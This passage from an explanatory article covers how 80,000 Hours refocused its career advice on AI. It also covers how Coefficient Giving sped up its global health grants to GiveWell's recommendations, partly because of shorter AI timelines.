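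The change was also less complete than some critics feared. The podcast team expected about 80% of its episodes to cover AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years. The job board automated more of its selection of jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare. The head of advising said in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that advisers would still talk to people interested in any of the charity's top problems, though applicants not mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar. In September 2026 the website, including the page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, still listed engineered pandemics, factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems. Old articles go out of date unless someone revises them, but 80,000 Hours could return to these subjects without starting from nothing.

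It is less clear what would make 80,000 Hours return to many causes. One commenter warned that it could lose credibility for years if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative level. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer, and said that slow progress would probably be worse for the charity's impact but better for the world. Another commenter asked for a public commitment to go back to many causes if, say, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, but would have a reasonably high threshold for changing course. A published test would have been better, because staff hired for their interest in AGI are likely to find reasons to keep focusing on it. MacAskill, who thought there was a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI would not arrive within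 ten years, described his own focus as a plan for the next five.

On balance, the decision was reasonable if AI outweighs other causes and other organisations can take over some of the neglected work. Staff didn't justify it by saying that AI had made work on other causes pointless, which would have been a bad reason. Cody Fenwick, one of the staff who replied, called it "incredibly valuable" that people continue to reduce existing suffering.

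### Faster giving to global health

Shorter timelines were part of the case for the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving committed to GiveWell's recommendations in July 2026, so they gave it a reason to spend more on a cause unrelated to AI. By comparison, GiveWell committed $418 million in grants from all its donors in 2025, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The $1 billion supports grants for work such as vaccination teams in remote parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and iron-enriched flour in India.

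Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to the large amount of future philanthropy the funder expected, and names the rapid advance of AI as a secondary factor. If people manage transformative AI safely, it could make the whole world much richer and reduce the need for health aid. A fixed pot of money for global health then does more good if the funder spends it before that happens. For example, a funder with $10 billion that expects poor countries to need it for 20 years might spend $500 million a year. If it comes to expect that the need will largely disappear after ten years, it should spend about $1 billion a year.

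This is the argument that AI will solve the other problems, but with the opposite practical conclusion. Someone who can move money freely between causes may take it as a reason to leave global health for AI, while a funder that has set money aside for global health takes it as a reason to spend that money sooner. Coefficient Giving sets money aside in this way, and it has also begun to study what transformative AI would mean for its health grants. Berger and his colleague Otis Reid had different timelines, so the decision did not require agreement on a date.

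Shorter timelines were only a small part of the reason for the funding increases that followed. In September, Coefficient Giving announced in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it would extend the acceleration to its whole health and wellbeing portfolio, and asked whether the field had enough fundable plans to absorb the new money. In July it had called the increase a one-off surge, but on November 30, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced another $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years. Reid attributes the new commitment mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to give faster, and also to expected growth in other giving, but does not list AI timelines among the reasons. Spending again lagged behind the promises, and by the end of November Coefficient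 Giving had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommended grants for 2026, a little over a third of the year's $1 billion.
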